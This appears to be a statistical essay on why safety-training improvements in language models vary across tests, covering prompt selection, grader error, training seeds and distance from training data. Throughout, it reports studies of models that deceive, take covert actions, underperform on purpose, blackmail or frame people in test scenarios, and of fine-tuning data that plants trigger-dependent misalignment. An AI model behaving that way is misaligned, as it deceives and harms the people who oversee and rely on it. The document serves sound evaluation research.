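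A category's prompts and grading may change from one report to the next even when its name stays the same. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, gives GPT-5.1 Thinking a failure rate of 16.3% on nonviolent illicit behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published a month later, gives the same model a rate of 1.0%. OpenAI warns in later cards that changes to its policies, graders and datasets make scores from different cards hard to compare.

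A single failure rate also counts mild and serious failures the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that training a model to keep its output safe, instead of to refuse certain requests outright, shifted responses from more severe to less severe categories of harm. If a model still fails but does less damage, its failure rate doesn't show the improvement.

### Why equal shifts can look unequal

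Sets of prompts can show different effects even if training helps equally on every prompt. Suppose that training lowers the log-odds of failure by 2 on every prompt. In one set, every prompt has a 48% probability of eliciting a failure. In another, half the prompts are at 1% and half at 95%, so the average is also 48%.

| Set | Rate before training | Rate after training | Reduction factor | Log-odds shift calculated from the averages |
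|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 48% | 48% | 11% | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Half at 1%, half at 95% | 48% | 36% | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In the second set, the 95% prompts have 99% of the weight, and their failure rate falls only to 72%. The log-odds shift calculated from the averages is therefore 0.5, a quarter of the true one. This effect, called non-collapsibility, also makes a drug look slightly weaker in a trial with both smokers and non-smokers, but the distortion is much larger here because the probabilities are further apart.

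The distortion occurs only when the set includes prompts on which the model usually fails. If the baseline failure rate were below 10% on every prompt, a shift of 2 would reduce failures by a factor of between 6.8 and 7.4 on each prompt and on the set as a whole. Tests made of ordinary requests to a well-behaved model should therefore be distorted less than tests that target its known weaknesses.

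This weakens the earlier argument that baseline rates explain little of the gap between the thirtyfold and twofold results, because that argument used only Chat Deception's average baseline of 31.4%. Suppose the model was deceptive about 97% of the time in a third of the conversations and almost never in the others. The average would still be about 31.4%, and applying o3's log-odds shift of 3.6 to every conversation would lower it to about 14.2%. Such a split is plausible if, in some tasks, the only honest report the model can give is that it failed.

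Two explanations fit the Chat Deception result, and repeated sampling could distinguish them. If the training had no effect on some conversations, their deception rates would stay the same. If it shifted every conversation equally, the rate in the worst third would fall from 97% to about 44%.

### Whether training fixes the worst prompts

If safety training shifts the log-odds of failure equally on every prompt, the failure rate falls by the smallest factor on the worst prompts, which also have the most weight. It therefore matters whether training reduces failures on these prompts as much as it does on average, but there is little direct evidence about this.

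*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) studies a related problem, how to keep a safe model safe when someone fine-tunes it on data that includes harmful examples. It compares defenses by the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds 0.4 and by a high quantile of harm probability across prompts. When half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the paper's own method had the lowest or nearly the lowest score on both measures, so its benefit was not confined to the easier prompts.

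For the Llama model, however, the higher quantiles were close to 1 under every defense, so the paper had to use the median instead. Some prompts therefore led to harmful responses almost every time, whichever defense was in place.

The choice of training examples may affect which prompts a model learns to handle safely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered. They then fine-tuned the model on one group or the other, with the same one-sentence refusal as the target response. For all three models they tried, training on the prompts the model had answered led to lower attack success rates on three benchmarks. They measured only averages, so the result doesn't show whether safety improved as much on the most dangerous prompts as on the rest.

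Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. In the StrongREJECT tests, Angell and colleagues found that one Llama model gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they took few samples, but to more requests when they took 1,000 samples per request. A ranking based on one response per prompt mostly reflects the prompts on which a model fails often, and may not hold for rarer failures.

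### Selecting prompts because a model failed

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. A tester samples one response to each and keeps the roughly 200 prompts on which the model failed, so the recorded failure rate on these prompts is 100%. If the tester samples the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 40, which looks like a fivefold improvement although nobody has trained the model. This is regression to the mean. The tester selected these prompts because the model happened to fail on them once, but its chance of failing on each is still 20%.

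When prompts differ in their probability of failure, selecting the ones that failed also changes the mix. Suppose that 900 prompts have a 1% probability of failure and 100 have a 50% probability, for an average of 5.9%. On average, one round of sampling will select 9 of the 1% prompts and 50 of the 50% prompts. If the tester samples the same model again on these 59 prompts, its expected failure rate will be 42.5%. In general, if pᵢ is the probability of failure on prompt i, the expected rate on the second try is Σpᵢ²/Σpᵢ, which is higher than the original average unless all the probabilities are equal.

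Sampling the old model again prevents the false fivefold improvement, but it doesn't make the comparison with a new model fair. Suppose the new model also fails on 5.9% of the 1,000 prompts, but its weak points are unrelated to the old model's. The old model will fail 42.5% of the time on the selected prompts, and the new one 5.9%. The new model appears seven times safer, although the two are equally safe on the full set.

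The size of this bias depends on how much the models' failures overlap. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. These counts and the total of 1,535 harmful responses imply that when one model failed on a prompt, on average between 37% and 68% of the other models failed on it too. Each model gave only about one response per prompt, so some of the disagreement is due to chance. A fine-tuned model should share more failures with the model it came from than unrelated models share with each other, so the bias should be smaller in a before-and-after comparison.

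Older tests of language understanding had the same problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered four datasets to make them hard for a chosen model, then tested 18 models on them. The filtered sets were harder for every model, but disproportionately so for the model used to filter them. They also contained more examples on which human annotators disagreed. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that under such filtering, the models' ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model dropped in the ranking when the filter was its own pretrained base. This last result matters for safety fine-tuning because the baseline and the trained model are closely related.

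Selection can also hide new failures. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this kind of filtering can remove a test's coverage of whole skills that the filtering model has already mastered. A safety test built only from an old model's failures likewise contains few prompts that the old model handled well, so it is a poor way to check whether training has made responses to those prompts worse.

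### Safety tests built from failures

OpenAI's best-known test of this type is now called Challenging Prompts. OpenAI introduced a harder set of conversations because its recent models scored almost perfectly on the older one, so it could no longer show small improvements. According to later system cards, the company built the harder set around cases that its existing models did not handle well. Williams and colleagues describe the prompts as "adversarially selected" and found that they predicted changes in real traffic less well than unselected conversations did.

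Prompt selection greatly affects the failure rate. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the Challenging Prompts about harassment, but OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's outputs in ordinary use would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second.

OpenAI reports scores for the latest versions of its older models instead of counting every selected prompt as a failure, so its comparisons should avoid the crudest form of regression to the mean. They are still biased against the models whose failures were used to select the prompts. For the jailbreak tests in the table above, attacker models wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that the older models' low scores are therefore "expected". The factor of 50 for severe biology prompts reflects both a real improvement and this bias, and the published scores don't show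 how much each contributes.

The same two models compare differently on other tests in the same card. On cybersecurity jailbreaks, the failure rate fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra. On a set of cybersecurity prompts labeled as production chat, it rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

A smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, also improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by much more in some tests than in others. Misrepresentation fell by a factor of nearly 8 on coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to elicit dishonesty, and failures fell by a factor of nearly 16 in a test with a broken search tool. When OpenAI replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks, flags for more serious misbehavior fell only from 66 to 42, a factor of 1.6. The tests measured different behaviors, so the way prompts were selected is only one possible reason for the difference.

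Choosing prompts on which earlier models failed does not always inflate the measured improvement. OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts: typical conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made about 30% fewer on the first two and over 60% fewer on the third. Neither model improved noticeably more on the reported failures than on the typical conversations, possibly because the reports concerned several earlier models and the prompts were therefore not selected for GPT-5.5 Instant's errors in particular.

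### Choosing prompts without favoring a model

Testers can avoid this problem by choosing prompts without looking at either model's responses, then sampling new responses from both models. Drawing conversations at random from past traffic comes closest to this, but it is inefficient when failures are rare. At GPT-5.5's estimated failure rate for harassment, a tester would need about 180,000 responses to expect 100 failures.

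Testers can instead select prompts by what the user wrote. For one test in its *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI took the 200 conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. This rule doesn't depend on how any model responded to that message, so it avoids regression to the mean, though the resulting prompts are still unlike ordinary traffic. Selecting prompts this way may also find few failures. In the seven-model study, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% of all prompts drew a harmful response from any model.

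A tester who wants to concentrate on known failures can still estimate the failure rate for the full set by keeping a random sample of the other prompts. In the example with 1,000 prompts and an average failure rate of 5.9%, the tester would keep the 59 prompts on which the old model failed and a random tenth of the 941 on which it did not. The tester would then sample both models again on all of these prompts and count each result from the random tenth ten times. This would give unbiased estimates of both models' failure rates on the original 1,000 prompts, and the test would include some of the prompts on which training might have caused new failures.

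## Variation produced by sampling, graders and training runs

Even if safety training cut failures by the same factor on every set of prompts, the measured factors would differ, because each comes from a limited number of responses, an imperfect grader and usually a single training run. Only variation larger than these three sources would produce needs another explanation.

### Sampling error

When a tester collects one response to each of n prompts, the standard error of the measured failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the truth. If the models before and after training respond to separate samples of n prompts, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

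√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

Suppose training lowers the true failure rate from 10% to 1% on every test set, and each set has 500 prompts. The standard error of the absolute reduction is 1.4 points, so nearly all sets will show a reduction of between 6 and 12 points. The reduction factor varies much more, because it depends on the number of failures left after training, which is only about five per set. About 95% of the measured factors will lie between 4 and 25. If a paper reports ten such sets, the largest factor will typically be four or five times the smallest, although the true factor is 10 on all of them.

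However, sampling error cannot explain the gap between the thirtyfold and twofold results of OpenAI's anti-scheming training. If the training had reduced deception thirtyfold on Chat Deception, even a test of only 100 conversations would have had about one deceptive response, and the chance of getting 14 would be practically zero.

Smaller gaps deserve more suspicion. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, notes that when the same model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Making many comparisons adds to the problem. Ten prompt sets allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and about two of them will look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the true effects are identical. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) corrects for this when ranking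 several models on the same questions. Ranking prompt sets by measured effect requires a similar correction.

### Shared prompts and repeated samples

Developers usually run both models on the same prompts, which cancels part of the luck in choosing them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference in this case as

√(SE₀² + SE₁² − 2r × SE₀ × SE₁),

where SE₀ and SE₁ are the two models' own standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on the same prompts. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever it is practical, because models tend to find the same questions hard and the extra precision costs nothing.

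Pairing helps less when training works very well. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the trained model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed on, pairing shrinks the standard error by 37%. If the rate falls from 10% to 1%, pairing can shrink it by at most 10%, because the trained model handles nine in ten of the prompts that the old one failed on, so the two models' scores are only weakly correlated.

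Treating repeated responses to one prompt as independent observations makes a result look far more precise than it is. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. If a tester samples 20 responses to each of 100 prompts, the formula that treats all 2,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. The correct figure is 2.7 points, only slightly below the 2.9 points from a single response per prompt, because the test still contains only about ten prompts on which the model fails.

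Miller's general formula for the squared standard error is (V + W/K)/n, where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses per prompt, V is the variance of the failure probability between prompts, and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. Raising K reduces only the W/K term. If the tester cares only about those 100 prompts, V drops out and the standard error in the example is 0.2 points. But comparing effects between prompt distributions requires treating each test set as a sample from a larger population, so V must be included.

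The same applies to prompts that resemble each other, such as translations of one question or one jailbreak template wrapped around many requests. Analysts can account for this by treating each group as a cluster. In a bootstrap, they draw whole clusters at random with replacement, recompute the effect, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the effect varies. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because it uses several paraphrases of each. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

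A model's temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so a yes/no question that it gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce. In safety tests, a prompt that elicits a failure 5% of the time may also seem safe at temperature zero.

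### How grader errors shrink a reduction factor

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly bad responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

If training lowers the true rate of a behavior from 13% to 0.4%, as OpenAI reported for o3's covert actions, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would measure a reduction by a factor of about 9 instead of 32. The observed rate would be 0.9 × 13% + 1% × 87%, or about 12.6%, before training and 0.9 × 0.4% + 1% × 99.6%, or about 1.4%, afterwards. Even if training eliminated the behavior, the observed rate would still be 1%, so the measured factor could not exceed 12.6.

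The next table applies the same true fall to graders of different quality.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rates | Absolute reduction | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13% to 0.4% | 12.6 points | 32.5 |
| 45% | 0% | 5.9% to 0.2% | 5.7 points | 32.5 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 11.8% to 0.5% | 11.3 points | 26 |
| 90% | 1% | 12.6% to 1.4% | 11.2 points | 9.3 |
| 90% | 5% | 16.1% to 5.3% | 10.7 points | 3.0 |
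| 90% | 10% | 20.4% to 10.3% | 10.1 points | 2.0 |

If a grader misses the same share of failures before and after training, the measured absolute reduction shrinks but the factor doesn't change. False positives hardly affect the absolute reduction, but they can turn a thirtyfold effect into a twofold one. If one dataset comes with a grader like the third row's and another with one like the fifth row's, the same training will appear to work nearly nine times better on the first.

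A grader with the same error rates on both models can't make a factor look larger than it is. OpenAI measured 0.4% on the covert-action tests, so the false-positive rate there was at most about 0.4%. A higher rate would have produced a higher figure even if the model had taken no covert actions.

### Graders that differ between datasets

Even a single grader can have different error rates on different datasets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels of responses that four models gave to HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack. The graders' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request. The variation between attacks and subjects could produce false differences between prompt sets. On average, the graders were only slightly better than a coin flip in a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. This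 average understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labeled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals.

Published error rates may also use a different denominator from the formula above, which needs false positives as a share of truly safe responses and false negatives as a share of truly unsafe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader against experts on 270 responses and reported a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. These appear to be shares of all 270 responses, equal to 10 and 26 mistakes. Combined with the reported precision of 94.4%, these counts imply that about 76 responses were safe, which gives a false-positive rate of about 13% (10 of 76) and a sensitivity of about 87%. With those error rates, a true fall from 13% to 0.4% would be measured as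 a fall from 23% to 14%, a factor of only 1.7.

After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its measured rate of harmful responses rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. The single-letter answers they found made a loss of ability look like a loss of safety. Across the checkpoints of a smaller Qwen model, the measured rate rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a separate language model. They recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score.

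This problem can also inflate the apparent benefit of a safety intervention. The same researchers tried SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the changes made by fine-tuning to preserve a model's earlier safety behavior. When the smaller Qwen model was fine-tuned on the science questions, the lowest harm score from any SafeLoRA version was 4.5%, compared with 48.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, a factor of 11. For school mathematics, the scores were 6.6% and 8.5%, a factor of 1.3. SafeLoRA also made the models' responses more coherent, so part of the factor of 11 probably reflects fewer stray letters rather than fewer harmful responses. Choosing the version with the lowest score also exaggerates the benefit.

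Incoherent answers are less likely to explain another of their results. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the mathematics problems and used Llama Guard to score its responses to four benchmarks. The final model's harm rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Used alone, these two benchmarks would have led to opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning made the model safer.

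The reversal may reflect a real difference between the prompts, but each benchmark has only about 500 prompts, so it could partly be chance. The original model's harm rate over all four benchmarks was 5.1%. At rates like that, the difference between two individual models has a 95% margin of error of nearly 3 points if their results aren't paired by prompt. A reversal within that margin would be weak evidence that fine-tuning affects the two kinds of prompt differently.

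### Correcting for grader error

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The analyst estimates the two error rates from a calibration set of responses that people have labeled. When both models share the same error rates, the denominator cancels out of the reduction factor, so only the false-positive rate matters:

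corrected factor = (observed rate before − false-positive rate) / (observed rate after − false-positive rate).

The correction works poorly for rare failures. In the example with observed rates of 12.6% and 1.4%, an estimated false-positive rate of 1% recovers the true factor of 32, but an estimate of 0.5% would give a factor of 14, and an estimate of 1.3% would give about 200. A grader that wrongly flags 5 of 500 acceptable responses in a calibration set could have any of these false-positive rates. If the estimate exceeds the observed rate, the corrected rate is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. No correction is possible when an insensitive grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer-service transactions, encountered this case and concluded that a rate near zero from such a grader is almost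 no evidence about the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that calibrating a grader on one model and reusing the result for another is also risky. Fiedler measures grader quality as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 on a Gemma model's. In one of the two subjects studied, a comparison with shared calibration confidently ranked the wrong model first. The bias is inversely proportional to the quality score, so the worst graders need separate calibration most.

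Safety training is likely to cause this problem because it deliberately changes how a model responds. Responses become easier to grade if the model learns to refuse in one standard sentence, but may become harder to grade if it learns to give partial, careful help. Suppose the false-positive rate in the example is 1% before training. The measured factor is then 22 if the rate falls to 0.2% after training, and 3.8 if it rises to 3%.

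A more practical correction is to have people read a random sample of the flagged responses from each model. The share that are actually bad is the grader's precision, and multiplying the observed rate by it removes the false positives. In the example, precision is 93% before training and 27% after, so the corrected rates are 11.7% and 0.36%, which gives the true factor of 32. The absolute rates are still slightly too low because they leave out the failures that the grader missed.

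### Differences between training runs

Developers usually report results for one trained model, but training involves chance. A random seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two general instruction datasets, and also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 checkpoints. They measured safety by the share of 440 unsafe SORRY-Bench requests that a model fulfilled.

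In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after the same training on the same data. Fine-tuning on the original datasets substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled with every seed, so the direction of the effect was reliable, but its size varied.

Fraser and colleagues also ran the benchmark five times on the same model at a temperature of 0.7. Scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, enough that chance differences between runs could change a researcher's interpretation. One model refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and complied in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate for every fine-tuned Llama model, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite. Temperature had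 no discernible effect for Mistral. The researchers recommend repeated runs for any study that compares the safety of different methods, and suggest that running one model five times may be more useful than running five models once each.

None of that training was meant to improve safety, but Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied safety training itself in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 75 small language models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets, the same safety training twice with different seeds. They then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

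With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so Chang and colleagues corrected for sampling noise. They estimated each model's reliability by correlating its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, then divided the raw correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The corrected correlation was 0.984 for two models that differed only in the safety-training seed, and 0.811 for two models from different pretraining runs on the same data.

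Repeating the safety training with a different seed barely changed which prompts a model was vulnerable to. It had more effect on the overall failure rate, where the seed accounted for 19% of the variance between models. Even so, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 67% of pairs that differed in safety-training seed, and in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

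When a developer tests one trained model on ten sets of prompts, all ten results come from the same training run. A lucky seed makes the training look better on every set, which biases the average effect but adds little spread between sets. The correlation of 0.984 suggests that this is roughly true, at least for small models and seeds that change only the order of examples. If so, random variation between training runs explains disagreements between papers better than it explains the spread within one paper. The correlation between pretraining runs is lower, which is a reason to doubt that one model's pattern of strong and weak effects will reappear in another.

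### Simulating a world with equal effects

The most direct way to measure how much spread chance produces is to create data in which the true effects are equal. The easiest way to do this, which needs no simulation, is to compare two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. A tester can run the same test on the model before safety fine-tuning, using every prompt set, and see how far the measured "effects" are from zero.

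Sampling noise alone can make two models swap places, so that one appears safer against one attack and the other against another. Some researchers cite such swaps as evidence that different models are safest against different attacks. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this evidence by simulating models that were all equally vulnerable to any given attack, with 139 trials for each attack success rate. In the simulation, 99.2% of model pairs swapped order on at least one of 16 attacks, compared with 43.8% in the real data.

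If the models were equally safe, each attack would be like a coin toss, and the same model would almost never come out ahead 16 times in a row. The lower real figure therefore shows that some models are safer overall. It doesn't show that every model has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Testing that requires a null hypothesis in which models may differ in average safety and attacks in average strength.

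Bhatti and Vaddina built such a null as well. It assumes that the log-odds of failure for model i under attack j are aᵢ + bⱼ, with one term for the model, one for the attack and none for their combination. The analyst fits these terms to the real table of failure rates and converts the results back to probabilities. The analyst then simulates the number of failures in each cell, using its fitted probability and real number of trials, and calculates how much of the variance in the simulated table seems to come from particular combinations of model and attack, known as the interaction. The simulation and calculation are repeated many times.

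| Dataset | Observed interaction share | Range without any true interaction (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 19 models and 16 attacks | 18.5% | 5.8% to 7.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, 43 models and 44 categories | 20.3% | 16.2% to 17.6% |

The two observed shares are similar, but noise accounts for about a third of the first and 84% of the second. Each SORRY-Bench category has only ten prompts, so when the true rate is 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of 14 points. The observed SORRY-Bench share is still slightly above the simulated range, which suggests a small real interaction.

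These tests compared different models, but the method adapts easily to safety training. The analyst assumes that the log-odds of failure on prompt set j are bⱼ before training and bⱼ − d after it, with the same shift d for every set. They then fit this model, simulate the counts, add the grader's estimated errors and record the spread in measured effects. If the real spread is larger than in 95% of simulations, chance and known grader error are unlikely to explain it. Random-effects models also estimate how much the true effects vary.

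The simulation must match the structure of the real data. If the test used repeated samples or families of similar prompts, drawing every response independently would understate the noise. Because of non-collapsibility, whole sets can also shift by different amounts even when every prompt shifts equally, so rejecting the null may show only that the sets contain different mixes of easy and hard prompts.

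### Which differences survive

Three of the gaps described earlier are far too large to be sampling error. The third column of the next table gives the grader false-positive rate that could have made the larger factor look like the smaller one.

| Smaller measured factor | Larger measured factor | False-positive rate that could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Deception, 2.2 | o3's covert actions, 32.5 | 14% |
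| GPT-5 update, self-harm tests, 2.6 | GPT-5 update, psychosis and mania tests, 9.1 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Sol, internal coding tasks, 1.6 | GPT-6 Sol, coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, nearly 8 | 0.08% |

With 1,000 conversations per test, the 95% interval for the factor runs from about 2.0 to 3.2 for self-harm and from 7.4 to 11.3 for psychosis and mania. For the internal coding tasks, the interval is 1.1 to 2.3. Testing more prompts would narrow these intervals but would not eliminate the differences between the factors.

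Grader error is harder to rule out. A 14% false-positive rate is high, but it is close to the 13% implied by the expert check of 270 responses. The coding result is the most sensitive to such errors, because serious misbehavior was so rare that one mistaken flag in every 1,300 tasks would be enough to hide an eightfold improvement. If false positives had hidden a thirtyfold reduction in Chat Deception, fewer than one in twenty of the trained model's flagged responses would really be deceptive, so reading a few dozen of them could show whether this happened.

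Sampling error often makes the exact size of a large factor unreliable, since a true factor of 10 can easily appear as 5 or 20 in a test with 500 prompts. It could also explain most differences between categories with only ten prompts each, and swaps in rank between models with similar failure rates. It does not explain the interaction between models and attacks in HarmBench. That interaction is good evidence that some models resist particular attacks better than their overall safety would predict, unless the grader's errors also depend on the combination of model and attack.

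## Distance between the training prompts and the test prompts

Safety training may reduce failures more on some test sets because their prompts resemble the training prompts. Researchers call a test out-of-distribution when its prompts differ from those in the training data, but prompts can differ in many ways, and a model that improves on prompts that differ in one way may not improve on prompts that differ in another. However, in one experiment, training on scenarios very similar to the test barely helped, and in another, training on health conversations made a model cheat less at coding.

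### Four kinds of distance

| What differs | Example of training | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Honest answers about health | Honest answers about law |
| Type of failure | Not breaking rules secretly | Not underperforming on purpose |
| The model's role | Advising a user who faces a dilemma | Facing the dilemma itself |
| Wording | One phrasing of a request | A paraphrase of it |

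A test can be close to the training data in one respect and far from it in another. The covert-action tests in OpenAI's anti-scheming study included failures other than the one type used in training, but they kept the incentive to misbehave. The result was weaker on Chat Deception, which doesn't have such elaborate scenarios. This is consistent with the idea that effects shrink with distance, but the tests differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

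Prompts that differ in only one respect give cleaner evidence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip. This shows how sharply a model can separate prompts by subject, though not how far the effects of safety training spread, because the training here was harmful.

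Similar wording can also matter more than similar meaning. In another experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when the system prompt told them the opposite, never to adopt unexpected characters.

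### Why narrow training may not spread

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so any training example could in principle affect any response. The size of the effect depends on how much the two responses rely on the same weights. For each response, one can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise the response's log-probability. Let g be the gradient for a training response and h the gradient for a response to some other prompt. A small training step of size η then changes the log-probability of the other response by about

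η × (g · h),

where g · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the responses rely on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the training has almost no effect on the other prompt. A positive sum makes the other response more likely, and a negative sum makes it less likely. The distance that matters is therefore a difference in how the model processes two prompts, and people may not be able to see it by reading them.

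Training data can also fail to show where a new behavior should stop. If every example shows an AI agent declining to blackmail someone, the data fit both the rule "never blackmail" and the broader rule "never harm people to reach a goal". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) proposes that models apply a new behavior too widely when their fine-tuning examples are not varied and distinct enough to show where it doesn't belong. It also suggests, without testing the idea, that narrow safety training may teach refusal habits that transfer poorly to other subjects.

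The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues fit this proposal. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned only on insecure code also misbehaves on many unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they added a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The chats had apparently taught the model to behave well in chats without much changing its behavior around code.

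Corrective training after harmful training is closer to safety fine-tuning, and it had a similar limit. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions but were about ten times as common with the Python prompt, at 0.41%. Each condition had about 2,400 answers, so the comparison is roughly ten misaligned answers against one. This is good evidence that some misbehavior remained on prompts similar to the original training data, but the factor of ten is very imprecise.

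### Anthropic's training on ethical dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared training data at different distances from the same three tests. The tests give a model a goal in a fictional scenario and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across the tests.

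The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and kept only those in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Training on these lowered the rate of unethical choices in the test only from 22% to 15%, despite the similarity of the scenarios.

They then changed the responses and kept the same kind of scenario. While generating the transcripts, they added instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and they removed these instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million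 tokens lowered it to about 1%. The number of examples doesn't explain the advantage over the first dataset, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

The most efficient dataset was much less like the test. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be able to do without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations.

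Claude wrote this advice in several steps. In the last one, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehavior after training was 19%, barely below the original 22%. When they left out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' prompts, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error.

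| Training prompts | Rate with the weaker responses | Rate with the better responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test | 15% | 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice to users | 19% | about 1% |

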